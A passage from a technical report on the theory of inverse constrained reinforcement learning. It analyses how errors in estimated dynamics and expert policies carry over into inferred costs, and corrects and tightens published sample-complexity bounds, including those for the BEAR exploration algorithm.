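With H = 10 and rewards accurate to within ε = 0.01, optimal action-values are accurate to within 0.1 and the learned policy loses at most 0.2. The factor of 2 arises because the estimated rewards can overstate the learned policy's value by Hε and understate the best policy's value by the same amount. A small loss does not imply accurate rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the loss is zero even if the estimated rewards are far from the true ones.

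The link between cost and lost reward is less simple, because under a budget a small difference in cost can change which action is best. Under a hard constraint, the best policy earns 0.95 if the shortcut has a cost of 0 but only 0.90 if it has a cost of 0.001, and replacing 0.001 with a smaller positive cost does not reduce the loss. With a positive budget, the loss shrinks along with the error in long-run cost, as long as some policy has a long-run cost strictly below the budget.

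Accuracy can also be defined without distances between sets. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show that the feasible reward set cannot be learned efficiently when the number of states is very large, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They instead score each reward by how far the expert's performance under it falls short of the best possible. The score is zero for a feasible reward and small for one that almost explains the expert. It measures performance only from the start of an episode, so it doesn't require knowing the expert's policy in states the expert never enters.

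A similar score for costs would have to measure both how much reward the expert forgoes and how far it exceeds the budget. In the running example, an estimate with no costs would score 0.05 on the first and 0 on the second. A learner with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept this estimate and miss the constraint, whereas the Hausdorff distance assigns the same mistake the largest possible error.

### Choosing a measure

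Measuring error by the largest difference in cost suits someone who wants to identify what the expert was avoiding, or to use the costs in another environment, where an agent may often visit state-action pairs that were rare in the original one. Yue and colleagues show that, under a hard constraint, a feasible cost keeps an agent off a forbidden pair in a new environment if that pair must also be forbidden there. This only requires the cost to be positive, so its exact value doesn't matter.

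For planning in the same environment with a soft constraint, the long-run cost from the start state is more useful because it is in the same units as the budget. If a policy stays within the budget under the estimated cost, and its estimated and true long-run costs differ by at most 0.1, then its true cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.1. This requires the estimate to be close to the cost the expert obeyed, but an accurate estimate is only guaranteed to be close to *some* feasible cost. Weighting by visits is the realistic choice when the learner has to explore by acting, but the resulting costs are less safe to transfer.

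Whether a guarantee should cover the whole set of costs depends on who will choose from the set, and when. If an engineer may pick any member after seeing the results, only a whole-set guarantee covers the choice. If a fixed rule will pick one, it takes fewer samples to guarantee accuracy only for the cost that the rule would select from the true set, but the rule may select a quite different cost when applied to the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues leave open the corresponding question for rewards.

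## How errors in the dynamics and the expert's policy become errors in the cost

A learner builds its set of costs from estimates P̂ and π̂, because it never has the true transition probabilities P or expert policy π. A 2024 preprint by Yue and colleagues derives in full how errors in the two estimates carry over to the costs, but some steps need correcting.

### Pairing each true cost with an estimated one

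Every feasible cost has the form c = A_r·ζ + (E − γP)V. The estimated set contains costs of the same form, with Â_r and P̂ in place of A_r and P. To find a neighbour for a given c in the estimated set, one can keep its ζ and V and replace only what the learner had to estimate:

ĉ = Â_r·ζ + (E − γP̂)V

When we subtract one from the other, the term EV cancels, which leaves

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ|(P − P̂)V| + |A_r − Â_r|·ζ

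The first term is the error in predicting the expert's long-run cost after the action. The second is the error in the action's extra reward, converted into cost at the rate ζ. Under a hard constraint, V is zero, so only the second term remains.

In the running example, let the true p be 0.05 and the estimate 0.02, and let the shortcut cost 1. The true advantage is 0.05, so ζ = 20. The estimated advantage is 0.08, so keeping ζ fixed gives ĉ = 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is off by 0.6. The estimated set also contains a cost of 1, with ζ = 12.5, so keeping ζ fixed makes the algebra easy but doesn't find the closest cost in that set.

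The neighbour may also fall outside the permitted range of costs, from 0 to C_max. With an estimate of 0.11, the same calculation gives ĉ = −0.2. Metelli and colleagues point out the same flaw in earlier work on rewards and fix it with a modified construction. For hard constraints, raising negative values to 0 and lowering values above C_max to C_max is enough, because this never moves ĉ further from c. Soft constraints need more care, because changing the cost of the expert's own actions changes the expert's total cost, which must equal the budget.

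### The error in the reward advantage

The advantage depends on both estimates, so we change them one at a time. We first replace π by π̂ in the true environment, then replace the true environment by the estimated one while keeping π̂. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from these two changes.

The simulation lemma covers the change of environment. It expresses the error in a policy's value under a wrong model as the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors along the policy's path:

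Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γPπ̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V̂

Here Q and Q̂ are the action-values of π̂ in the true and estimated environments, and V̂ is its state-value in the estimated one. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γPπ̂ + (γPπ̂)² + …, with one term for each future step, and each row of the matrix sums to 1/(1−γ). So if no one-step error exceeds e, the action-values are off by at most γe/(1−γ). An advantage is the difference between two values, so its error is at most 2γe/(1−γ), or 18e for γ = 0.9.

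The preprint applies Hoeffding's inequality to (P − P̂)V̂, although V̂ depends on the same samples as P̂. This is easy to fix, because exchanging the roles of P and P̂ gives an equally valid identity that contains the policy's value in the true environment, which doesn't depend on the sampled transitions.

For the change of policy there is the policy-mismatch lemma. The difference in value between two policies is the discounted sum, along the path of one of them, of what the agent loses at each step by choosing as that policy does:

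V^π − V^π̂ = (I − γπ̂P)⁻¹(π − π̂)Q^π

The entry of (π − π̂)Q^π for state s is the sum over actions of (π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))·Q^π(s,a). If the absolute value of this entry is at most e′ in every state, the error in the advantage is at most (1+γ)e′/(1−γ).

The preprint states this lemma with γPV^π where Q^π should be, which leaves out the immediate reward. If a run ends after a single choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, a policy that takes the 1 and a policy that takes the 0 have equal value under the preprint's version. The correction barely changes the bound. Q^π and V^π have the same maximum, so this part of the error grows only by a factor of 1/γ.

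The effective horizon enters the chain in several places:

| Source of a factor 1/(1−γ) | Term it affects |
|---|---|
| One-step errors add up along the trajectory | Advantage error |
| Reward values range up to R_max/(1−γ), which widens Hoeffding's interval | Advantage error |
| Cost values range up to C_max/(1−γ), which does the same | Transition error applied to V |
| Long-run costs add up errors in single costs | Both, if ε refers to long-run cost |

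(R_max is the largest possible reward.) For single costs, the advantage error therefore has two factors and the other term has one. In their ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues write that ICRL has higher sample complexity than correcting the reward because the learner must estimate the reward advantage. The table supports this explanation, since the difference comes from the first row. The formula for feasible rewards in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also penalises actions the expert avoids, but the penalty can be any non-negative number. The learner can tell which penalties are allowed without estimating an advantage, so errors along a whole trajectory don't contribute.

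### Why a small advantage gap magnifies errors

Under a hard constraint, an action with a positive reward advantage has ζ = c/A_r. The cost c can be as high as C_max, and the advantage A_r can be as low as the advantage gap g, the smallest non-zero absolute advantage over all pairs. So ζ can be as large as C_max/g. At p = 0.05, the shortcut's advantage is 0.05 and ζ can reach 20·C_max. At p = 0.099, the advantage is 0.001 and ζ can reach 1,000·C_max.

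If the shortcut is only slightly better than the detour, the learner needs a very precise estimate of p to detect the difference. When p = 0.05, an estimate within 0.05 of the true value is enough to tell which route is better. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 tries of the shortcut give such an estimate with probability at least 95%. When p = 0.099, the estimate must be within 0.001, which takes about 1.84 million tries for the same probability.

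Leaving ties aside, the bound |A_r − Â_r|·C_max/g is of little use for hard constraints. It falls below C_max only when the advantage error is smaller than g, and an error that small already guarantees that every estimated advantage has the correct sign. The learner therefore needs to estimate advantages to within g, in units of reward.

The general constants are also very pessimistic. With γ = 0.9, R_max = C_max = 1 and g = 0.05, the preprint's formula multiplies the basic Hoeffding width for observations between 0 and 1 by about 7,000, and only 9 of that comes from the transition error applied to V. The resulting bound falls below C_max only after about 25 million samples of each pair, times a logarithmic factor, whereas 738 tries of the shortcut are enough in the running example. The formula allows for rewards at every step of an endless run, with errors that all point the same way, while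 the agent in the example collects one reward and stops.

For soft constraints, C_max/g is too small a bound on ζ. The preprint derives it by treating V(s) − γΣP(s′|s,a)V(s′) as the expert's immediate cost in s, which is correct only if a is the expert's action. Suppose a tempting action has no immediate cost but leads to a state in which the expert incurs a cost of C_max at every step, while the expert's usual path from s has no cost. The action's cost advantage is then γC_max/(1−γ), or 9·C_max for γ = 0.9. In general, ζ can approach C_max/((1−γ)g), which adds a third factor of 1/(1−γ) to the advantage term and would add a factor of 1/(1−γ)² to the sample count.

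### What happens at an exact tie

If p is exactly 0.1, the shortcut and the detour are both worth 0.9, so the shortcut's reward advantage is zero. The expert never takes the shortcut, but it would gain no reward by doing so, so the minimal cost is zero.

The learner estimates p as the fraction of tries that reach the dead end. If that fraction is even slightly below 0.1, the estimated advantage is positive and the estimated set allows any cost on the shortcut up to C_max. The completeness condition still holds because the estimated set contains costs arbitrarily close to zero, but the accuracy condition fails by C_max because the only true cost is zero. More data does not help, since the chance that the fraction is below 0.1 rises from about 45% after 100 tries to about 49.5% after 10,000, and tends to one half.

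So no number of samples can give a 95% guarantee here, yet the published bound shrinks to zero as samples accumulate. In the ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues bound the Hausdorff distance using the smallest *positive* absolute advantage, so the minimum excludes ties. In this example g is 0.09, which comes from waiting. The assumption they carry over from the preprint requires a hard constraint or a deterministic expert, but doesn't exclude ties.

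The second half of the comparison is faulty. The first half, showing that every true cost has an estimated cost close to it, requires a bound on the true ζ, which the preprint supplies. The second half, showing that every estimated cost has a true cost close to it, requires a bound on the *estimated* ζ, which can be as large as C_max divided by the estimated advantage. If the estimated advantage is 0.001 and the true advantage is zero, the estimated ζ can be 1,000·C_max, and multiplying it by the error of 0.001 gives C_max. An estimated advantage of 0.000001 gives the same product.

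The opposite convention treats tied actions as forbidden, as the preprint's remark about equally rewarding routes would suggest. It fails instead when the estimate of p is above 0.1, because the learner then permits only a cost of zero and misses all the other costs up to C_max.

Dropping the minimality requirement removes the jump in the feasible set, but it also makes the dynamics irrelevant. If a cost function is zero on the expert's path, adding a tiny cost to every action the expert doesn't take makes the expert optimal under a hard constraint, whatever the dynamics are, because every other route then has some cost. This is a degenerate solution that forbids everything the expert did not do. It means that every cost function that is zero on the expert's path is arbitrarily close to a feasible one, so a learner who knows the expert's policy could achieve a Hausdorff distance of zero without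 sampling any transitions.

The jumps that Metelli and colleagues found for restricted classes of rewards have a similar cause. In their state-only example, the expert's first action leads to one of two states, and the reward can't depend on the action. In the true problem, the expert's action makes the first state slightly more likely than the alternative does, so that state's reward must be at least as high as the other's. In the estimated problem, the expert's action makes the first state slightly less likely, so the order must reverse. If the reward could depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action would make up for the difference. A similar example, with rewards that must be the same at every step, puts the sets at least 1/4 apart. In ICRL, the known reward has the same effect as these restrictions. The learner can't adjust it by 0.001 to restore a tie, so it has to add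 or remove a whole prohibition.

### A threshold for calling an action forbidden

A learner that knows g can fix this by calling an action forbidden only if its estimated advantage exceeds g/2. Suppose every advantage estimate is off by less than g/2. Any positive advantage is at least g, so its estimate is above g/2, while the estimate of a zero or negative advantage is below g/2. The learner therefore classifies every action correctly, including ties.

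At p = 0.1 the threshold is 0.045, so the learner wrongly forbids the shortcut only if it estimates p below 0.055. By Hoeffding's inequality, 911 tries keep the risk of that mistake under 5%.

The learner can't determine g from data alone. If p had been 0.099, g would have been 0.001, and a learner with a threshold of 0.045 would almost certainly have missed the constraint. No finite sample can distinguish 0.099 from every value between 0.099 and 0.1, so a learner that keeps sampling until each confidence interval excludes zero will usually never stop when there is a tie. A lower bound on g has to come from outside the data, for instance from knowing that all rewards and probabilities are multiples of some unit.

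A designer could instead choose the smallest advantage worth detecting, g₀, and use g₀/2 as the threshold. This gives a guarantee for actions with an advantage of at least g₀ and for those with none, but not for those in between. But a small advantage doesn't imply a small danger. The lower bridge might save the expert only a second and still have a lion on it. For safety it is better to err towards forbidding near-ties, which loses almost no reward in the environment where the learner collected its data. It can lose more in another environment where the same action is the only good one.

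### What the expert's policy costs to learn

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) says that earlier theory assumed either that the expert's policy is deterministic and fully known to the learner, or that the learner can query the expert in every state. Under the second assumption, the learner needs only one query per state to recover a deterministic expert's whole policy. With 100 states, 100 queries are enough to make the policy-mismatch term zero.

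An expert that randomises can require far more queries. Suppose that in each of 100 states the expert takes one of its actions only 1% of the time. To see all of these rare actions with 95% probability, the learner needs 754 queries per state, or 75,400 in total. If the expert can take actions with arbitrarily small probability, no fixed number of queries is enough for every problem.

For rewards, missing one of the expert's actions can matter a great deal. Metelli and colleagues show that the feasible reward set depends on which actions the expert plays, not how often, since an optimal expert plays only optimal actions. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar bound for several agents, whose policy term is non-zero only if the estimated policy plays an action that the expert never plays. This can't happen when the estimate consists of observed frequencies.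 But the bound only covers the direction from true rewards to estimated ones, and actions that the expert plays but the learner hasn't seen cause errors in the other direction. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible reward set "unstable" because changing the expert's action in a single state can shrink it from a continuum to a single reward. Recovering the set exactly therefore requires the exact policy almost everywhere.

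For hard constraints, the learner mostly doesn't need accurate estimates of the expert's probabilities, even though these enter the bound for costs through the reward advantage and make it look still more demanding. An optimal expert mixes only actions that are equally good, and the explicit formula for costs assumes this in every state. All the actions in the mixture then have the same Q^π, so (π − π̂)Q^π is zero for any estimate π̂ that uses only actions the learner has seen the expert take. A single observation per state therefore gives the right values even if the expert randomises. (With the preprint's γPV^π in place of Q^π, the terms do not cancel whenever the immediate rewards differ.)

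Rare actions can still cause errors when they tie in value with the expert's other actions. Suppose that p = 0.1 and the expert takes the shortcut 1% of the time. A learner that hasn't yet seen the expert take it may estimate a tiny positive advantage for the shortcut and wrongly forbid it. A threshold of g/2 prevents this once the transition estimates are accurate enough, so one query per state is then sufficient for both deterministic and randomising experts.

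Even after seeing both actions, the learner should rely on the three conditions rather than the explicit formula. Suppose the expert takes the detour and the shortcut equally often and the learner estimates p as 0.09. The shortcut then has an estimated value of 0.91 and the expert's mixture 0.905, so the shortcut's estimated advantage is +0.005. The formula would allow a cost of up to C_max on the shortcut, even though the expert takes it half the time, whereas the first condition sets that cost to zero.

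The expert's action probabilities matter when it mixes actions of unequal value, as in the coin toss between the two bridges under a budget of 0.5. A learner that sees one toss and assumes the expert is deterministic estimates the expert's value as 0.81 or 0.729, and either estimate is off by 0.0405. Estimating the value to within 0.005 with a 5% risk of failure takes 485 observations by Hoeffding's inequality. The three conditions exclude such experts, so the existing theory for costs does not cover the case in which learning the policy takes many observations.

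## Counting samples when any state can be queried

With a generative model, the learner can sample any state directly, so it is easy to convert an error bound into a number of samples. Yue and colleagues analyse the simplest plan, which samples every state-action pair equally often until the error bound is small enough.

### The loop and its stopping rule

The algorithm takes a target accuracy ε, a failure probability δ and a batch size, and then repeats three steps:

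1. Query the simulator equally often at each of the SA pairs. Every query returns a next state and one of the expert's actions in the queried state.
2. Update the estimates of the transition probabilities and of the expert's policy, which are just observed frequencies.
3. Calculate a confidence width for each pair, and stop if the largest width is at most (1−γ)ε.

The loop comes from reward learning. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a version for H-step tasks that stops when H times the largest width is at most ε.

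For costs, the width after N samples of a pair is

w(N) = σ·√( ln(36·SA·N²/δ) / (2N) ), where σ = γC·[R(3+γ)/g + 1 − γ] / (1−γ)²

Here C and R are short for C_max and R_max. The square root is the Hoeffding confidence width for observations between 0 and 1, and σ is the factor by which errors in the dynamics and the expert's policy are amplified in the cost. The algorithm also caps the width at C, because two costs between 0 and C can't differ by more than that. The 36 and the N² come from dividing δ across six inequalities for every pair and every value of N.

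### Solving for the number of samples

The loop stops once w(N)/(1−γ) ≤ ε. Squaring this and solving for N gives

N ≥ a·ln(hN²), where a = σ²/(2(1−γ)²ε²) and h = 36·SA/δ

N is on both sides, but on the right it is inside a logarithm and so has little effect. A lemma from the 2021 work of Metelli and colleagues shows that N = 4a·ln(2a√h) is always enough. Multiplying by the number of pairs and dropping constants and logarithms gives the bound in the 2024 preprint:

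n = Õ( γ²C²·[R(3+γ)/g + 1 − γ]²·SA / ((1−γ)⁶ε²) )

The ICLR version has an extra factor of 3γ², which is 2.43 at γ = 0.9 and does not change the order. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set is then complete and accurate to within ε in long-run cost. However, as already described, the guarantee fails if there are ties, and for soft constraints the proof covers only a cost function chosen in advance.

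### Six powers of the effective horizon

Three of the factors of 1/(1−γ) from the error analysis multiply together here: one from the range of the reward values, one from the build-up of one-step errors in the advantage, and one from converting single costs to long-run cost. The number of samples grows as the square of their product, so at γ = 0.9 each factor multiplies the number of samples by 100, and together they multiply it by a million.

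The term 1 − γ in the brackets represents the error in predicting the expert's long-run cost. It lacks the build-up factor, so on its own it would give only 1/(1−γ)⁴. It is usually negligible. For γ = 0.9, R = 1 and g = 0.1, it is 0.1, while the other term in the brackets is 39.

The exponent is six only if g stays the same as γ changes, and often it doesn't. Suppose a task has a single reward of 1 at the goal and the agent can wait. Waiting one step loses a fraction 1 − γ of the state's value, so g is at most 1 − γ, and the 1/g² in the bound raises the exponent to eight. In a task where rewards arrive at every step and every mistake is disastrous, g may be close to its maximum of R/(1−γ), which lowers the exponent to four. Soft constraints add two to any of these exponents when the advantage term dominates, because ζ can be larger than the preprint assumes.

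### What the bound gives on a small grid

The table uses a 7-by-7 grid with four moves (S = 49, A = 4), γ = 0.9, R = C = 1 and ε = 0.1. The third column puts back the logarithm and the factor of 1/2, with δ = 0.05, so it gives the number of samples at which the loop would stop.

| Advantage gap g | Bound without constants and logarithms | Samples when the loop stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4×10¹³ | 8.5×10¹⁴ |
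| 1 | 2.5×10¹¹ | 7.7×10¹² |
| 10 (the largest possible) | 3.8×10⁹ | 9.9×10¹⁰ |

A simulator producing a million transitions a second would need about 27 years to reach the stopping point for g = 0.1. Each query also requires an action from the expert, and collecting those is even less realistic. A person making one decision a second would need about 770,000 years to supply even 2.4×10¹³ actions. If the expert is deterministic, however, 49 well-chosen queries reveal the whole policy.

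A gap of 0.1 is optimistic for this grid. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the corner opposite the start, the shortest route takes 12 moves and is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. An agent that wastes its first move by walking into a wall loses a tenth of that, so g is at most about 0.03, and the bound without logarithms rises to about 2.5×10¹⁴. The discount factor has an even larger effect. At γ = 0.7, which Yue and colleagues use in one example, the same bound for g = 0.1 falls from 2.4×10¹³ to 1.8×10¹⁰.

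These figures are worst-case guarantees. Each has to hold for the hardest problem with the same S, A, γ, R, C and g, so it isn't an estimate of how many samples a learner will need on a particular grid.

Some of the excess is easy to remove. The loop's width depends only on N and constants, so the sampled outcomes do not affect when it stops. One could therefore calculate the stopping point and fix N before the first query, which makes the N² inside the logarithm unnecessary. For g = 0.1, this reduces the logarithm from about 70 to about 11.

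### A much smaller count for hard constraints

When the constraint is hard, there are no ties, and the learner knows the expert's policy, the learner needs only the signs of the reward advantages. This allows a better way to count samples, which takes four steps.

1. Every advantage that matters is at least g in absolute value, so the signs are right if every estimated advantage is off by less than g. (The expert's own actions have an advantage of zero, but the learner already knows that their cost is zero.)
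2. If no estimate of the average next-state value is off by more than e, no advantage is off by more than 2γe/(1−γ). It is therefore enough that e is less than (1−γ)g/(2γ).
3. The values in question are those of the expert's policy in the true environment. They don't depend on the samples and lie between 0 and R/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly.
4. Dividing δ equally among the SA pairs and solving for N gives

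N = 2γ²R²·ln(2SA/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴g²) samples per pair

This formula contains neither ε nor C, so making ε ten times smaller leaves the count unchanged, while the published bound grows by a factor of 100.

On the grid with δ = 0.05, the total is about 2.8 billion samples for g = 0.1, 28 million for g = 1 and 285,000 for g = 10. For g = 0.1, this is about 300,000 times fewer than the loop uses. Most of the saving is a factor of 10,000, which the loop needs to reduce the error in long-run cost from its maximum of C/(1−γ) = 10 to 0.1. This factor is unnecessary under a hard constraint, because the error drops to zero once every sign is right. The rest of the saving comes from smaller constants and a smaller logarithm.

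The running example needs far fewer samples still, because only the shortcut's risk p is unknown. With δ = 0.05, the earlier count of 738 tries for p = 0.05, where g = 0.05, rises to 4,612 for p = 0.08, where g = 0.02. Errors in one direction do no harm, so a one-sided version of the inequality can be used, which reduces these counts to 600 and 3,745. For this one pair, the general formula would require about 24 million tries at g = 0.05, which is 32,400 times 738. A factor of 100 comes from allowing values up to 10 when the agent can earn at most 1, and a factor of 324 comes from allowing errors to build up over a run that ends at once.

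Someone who knows that a task gives a single reward of 1 can therefore replace R/(1−γ) with 1 in the third step, which reduces the grid's total for g = 0.1 to 28 million. In the general case, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the actual variance of the next-state values, would probably remove one factor of 1/(1−γ). The dependence on 1/g² is unavoidable, because telling p = 0.08 from p = 0.12 is like telling two biased coins apart, and no method can do that with many fewer flips.

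### The stopping rule needs a number the learner doesn't have

The width w(N) contains g, which depends on the true reward advantages and therefore on the true transition probabilities. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, so the algorithm as written can't check its stopping condition. It can check the corresponding rule for reward corrections, because the width in that rule contains only known quantities.

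One solution is for the designer to supply a lower bound on g. A low bound is safe but requires more samples, and guessing ten times too low means about a hundred times as many. Guessing too high is worse, because the learner then stops early and reports a guarantee that doesn't hold. Suppose p is 0.095, so g is 0.005, but the designer assumes a bound of 0.05 and allows 738 tries. About one time in three, the learner will conclude that the shortcut was never worth taking and miss the constraint.

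Estimating g from the same data is no safer. After 100 tries, the estimate of p is a multiple of 0.01, so the estimated gap for the shortcut is either zero or at least 0.01, which is twice the true value. A stopping rule that relies on this estimate may stop too early on the problems that need the most data.

For hard constraints, the learner does not need to know the gap g. It calculates a confidence interval for each advantage, using only R, γ, δ and the number of samples, and stops when every interval for an action the expert avoids excludes zero. If all the intervals are valid, the signs of these advantages are correct. The loop stops at the latest when the half-width falls below g/2, so the number of samples adapts to the true gap. Here the stopping point depends on the data, so the N² inside the logarithm is needed.

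Not knowing g multiplies the number of samples by 4, because the intervals must shrink to half the gap, and a larger logarithm increases it further. On the grid with g = 0.1, the guaranteed total rises from 2.8×10⁹ to about 6×10¹⁰, which is still about 14,000 times smaller than the published rule's total. In the running example with p = 0.08, the learner would typically stop after roughly 30,000 tries instead of 4,612. If ties are possible, this rule also needs a smallest gap worth detecting, g₀.

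### Whether planning adds to the count

Planning with a learned cost also takes samples. In the preprint, Yue and colleagues argue that these samples don't change the order of their bound. They cite a textbook result that Õ(SA/((1−γ)³ε²)) samples are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal, fewer than inference requires. But that result is for problems without constraints, whereas an agent with a learned cost has to stay within a budget.

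The argument still holds if the policy may exceed the budget by a small amount, up to ε. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) obtains a bound of the same order for planning under this relaxed constraint. The algorithm draws all its samples at the start, then repeatedly solves an ordinary problem of maximising reward minus a weight times cost. It raises the weight when the resulting policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget. Every round uses the same samples, so the constraint adds computation but doesn't require more data. On the grid, the bound is about 2×10⁷ before logarithms, well below the smallest inference bound of 3.8×10⁹.

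Planning takes more samples if the policy must never exceed the budget. The number then depends on the Slater constant, which is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Both papers on planning write this constant as ζ, but ζ already has another meaning here, so this report uses κ. With a generative model, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues needs Õ(SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²κ²)) samples. The 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues cites a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm can't remove the dependence on κ.

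The extra factors come from the safety margin the planner leaves in its budget because it has only estimates of each policy's cost. It can lower the expected cost by x if it follows the most cautious policy with probability x/κ and the best policy otherwise. But the cautious policy may earn almost no reward, so this can reduce the expected reward by up to x/(κ(1−γ)). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.01 can reduce it by 1. To keep the loss below ε, the planner has to shrink its estimation errors by a factor of 1/(κ(1−γ)), which multiplies the number of samples by 1/(κ²(1−γ)²).

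If κ is small, planning can therefore need more samples than inference. On the grid with κ = 0.05, the bound for planning without violations is about 7.8×10¹¹, three times the inference bound for g = 1. The preprint's claim is false in this case if both stages use the same ε.

However, the two stages should not use the same ε if the goal is to respect the expert's actual constraint. A policy that stays within the budget under the learned cost can still exceed it under the true cost by as much as the error in long-run cost. A second safety margin prevents this but loses reward in the same way, so the error permitted in inference must also be multiplied by κ(1−γ). For κ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the error in long-run cost can be at most 0.0005. The inference bound for g = 1 then rises to about 10¹⁶, which again makes inference the stage that needs more samples.

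Hard constraints need a separate argument because a budget of zero leaves no positive κ, so the bound for planning without violations does not apply. The learned costs are positive only on actions that the expert avoids, so every state has at least one action with zero cost. The planner can therefore delete every action with a positive cost and solve the remaining problem without constraints. Any policy it finds has zero learned cost whatever the transition probabilities are, so no safety margin is necessary. Planning then takes Õ(SA/((1−γ)³ε²)) samples, as it does in the unconstrained case.

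This is below the published inference bound, but it can exceed the sharper count for hard constraints, which doesn't grow as ε shrinks. Ignoring logarithms, planning at γ = 0.9 needs more samples than that sharper count once ε is less than about a quarter of g. A learner that knows the expert's policy doesn't need to plan in the expert's environment, since that policy is already optimal there. It does need to plan when it uses the inferred costs in an environment with different rewards or dynamics. If only the rewards differ, it can reuse the transitions it collected for inference, so the total is the larger of the two stages' sample counts. If the dynamics differ, it has to collect new transitions.

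## Exploring an unknown environment from a start state

Outside a simulator, a learner can rarely choose which state to sample. A robot that needs data from the far end of a building has to drive there, and on the way it collects more samples from corridors it already knows. With trajectory access, the learner chooses a policy, and the policy and the environment together determine how often it visits each state-action pair.

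Suppose an episode (a run from the start state) visits a particular state-action pair at most once, and no policy reaches that pair with probability above q. Collecting N samples of the pair then takes at least N/q episodes on average. Yet the bound for learning by exploration in Yue and colleagues' 2024 preprint does not include q, and it has the same order in S, A, γ and ε as their bound for a generative model.

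### The BEAR algorithm

Their algorithm is called BEAR, for Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction. It uses the same confidence widths as uniform sampling, except that each width now depends on how often the learner has visited that particular pair. BEAR treats these widths as rewards, so the agent ignores the task and goes where its estimates are worst. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Give every pair a reward equal to its current width, and find the policy with the highest expected discounted total of these rewards.
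2. Run this policy for a fixed number of episodes. Every step yields a next state and one of the expert's actions in the visited state.
3. Update the estimated transition probabilities, the estimated expert policy and the widths.
4. Stop if the largest width, divided by 1−γ, is at most ε.

In the running example, an agent that has mostly taken the detour would next try the shortcut and waiting, because their widths are larger. If p = 0.05, trying the shortcut 738 times would put the agent in the dead end about 37 times, and all 738 tries would break the constraint.

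The first step has a gap because Yue and colleagues define the planning problem with the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The learner could plan with its estimates instead, or run a separate reinforcement learning algorithm that needs its own samples. They write that their theorem already includes the samples for planning, and they cite the same textbook bound as for uniform sampling. But that bound assumes a generative model, and BEAR has to plan again in every iteration.

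The widths themselves are also too large to guide the agent for a very long time. They cannot exceed C, the maximum cost, and at first they all equal C. On the 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the formula gives a value below C only after about 300 million visits to a pair. Until then every pair has the same reward, so BEAR has no reason to prefer one part of an endless task to another. A practical version needs much smaller constants than the theory allows. (In the preprint's gridworld experiments, BEAR's learned policies approach the expert's performance, though a variant called PCSE gets there with fewer samples.)

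### Expected visits instead of actual ones

The analysis has to relate the widths to the policies that BEAR has run. This is awkward because the number of visits to a pair is random. Yue and colleagues therefore use pseudo-counts, which are the expected numbers of visits under the policies run so far:

N̄(s,a) = Σ over past episodes, Σ over steps h, of Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step h)

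If one policy takes the shortcut in half of its episodes and another in a fifth, the shortcut's pseudo-count after 100 episodes of each is 50 + 20 = 70. (The preprint's formula has one term per iteration, so it needs an extra factor when an iteration runs several episodes.) Pseudo-counts appear only in the proof, because the learner can't calculate them without knowing the true transition probabilities.

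A lemma from earlier work on exploration shows that actual visits seldom fall far short of expected ones. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, for all pairs and iterations at once,

N(s,a) ≥ N̄(s,a)/2 − ln(2SA/δ)

On the grid with δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9, so a pseudo-count of 70 guarantees at least 26 visits. Once the pseudo-count reaches 36, the actual count is at least a quarter of it, so the proof can replace N by N̄/4 in the widths, which at most doubles them. For smaller pseudo-counts, the proof uses the fact that no width exceeds C.

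### Where travel drops out of the proof

The theorem states that if BEAR stops with accuracy ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ its estimated set is complete and accurate to within ε, and the number of samples is at most

n = Õ( σ̌²·SA / ((1−γ)²ε²) ), where σ̌ = max(σ, √2·C)

Here σ is the amplification factor from the bound for uniform sampling. At γ = 0.9, σ is at least 44C, so σ̌ = σ and the two bounds have the same order, including the sixth-power dependence on the effective horizon when g is fixed. Apart from logarithms, the two derivations differ only by a factor of 4, which comes from replacing N with N̄/4.

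The proof starts from the stopping rule. If the largest width is small enough, every pair has a pseudo-count of at least some N*, which is of order σ̌²/((1−γ)²ε²). The proof then replaces "at least N*" with "equal to N*" and sums over the pairs to get SA·N*. This replacement removes reachability from the bound. But the pseudo-counts sum to the total number of steps, so the argument only shows that this total is at least SA·N*, while the theorem needs an upper bound.

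With a generative model the replacement is harmless, because the learner can stop sampling each pair after exactly N* samples. A learner that has to reach each state from the start state can't do this. Suppose each episode goes from the start state to a remote state with probability 0.01, or to an ordinary state otherwise, and then ends. Suppose also that 738 visits to each of the three states would be enough. The proof's count would be 3 × 738 = 2,214 samples, but the learner needs about 73,800 episodes of two steps each, or 147,600 samples, nearly all of them from the start state and the ordinary state.

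A better proof could not fix the theorem. The preprint's error measure covers every state-action pair equally, so no bound in terms of S, A and γ can hold for arbitrarily remote states. Adding R, C and g to the bound doesn't help, since they don't depend on q either. Let the remote state be s₀ from the running example, where the expert takes the detour, and let p be either 0.05 or 0.15. If p is 0.05, the shortcut must have a cost, and if p is 0.15, its minimal cost is zero. A learner that never enters s₀ can't tell the two cases apart, so in one of them it is wrong about the shortcut's cost by as much as C. To have a 95% chance of entering s₀ at least once, the learner needs about 3/q episodes, which is 299 for q = 0.01 and about 3 million for q = 10⁻⁶.

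BEAR exceeds its bound much sooner than this argument suggests, because its stopping rule requires N* visits to every pair, including hard-to-reach ones. On a grid with 196 pairs, a state with q = 10⁻⁶ would raise the number of samples to thousands of times the theorem's total. If some state is unreachable, BEAR never stops.

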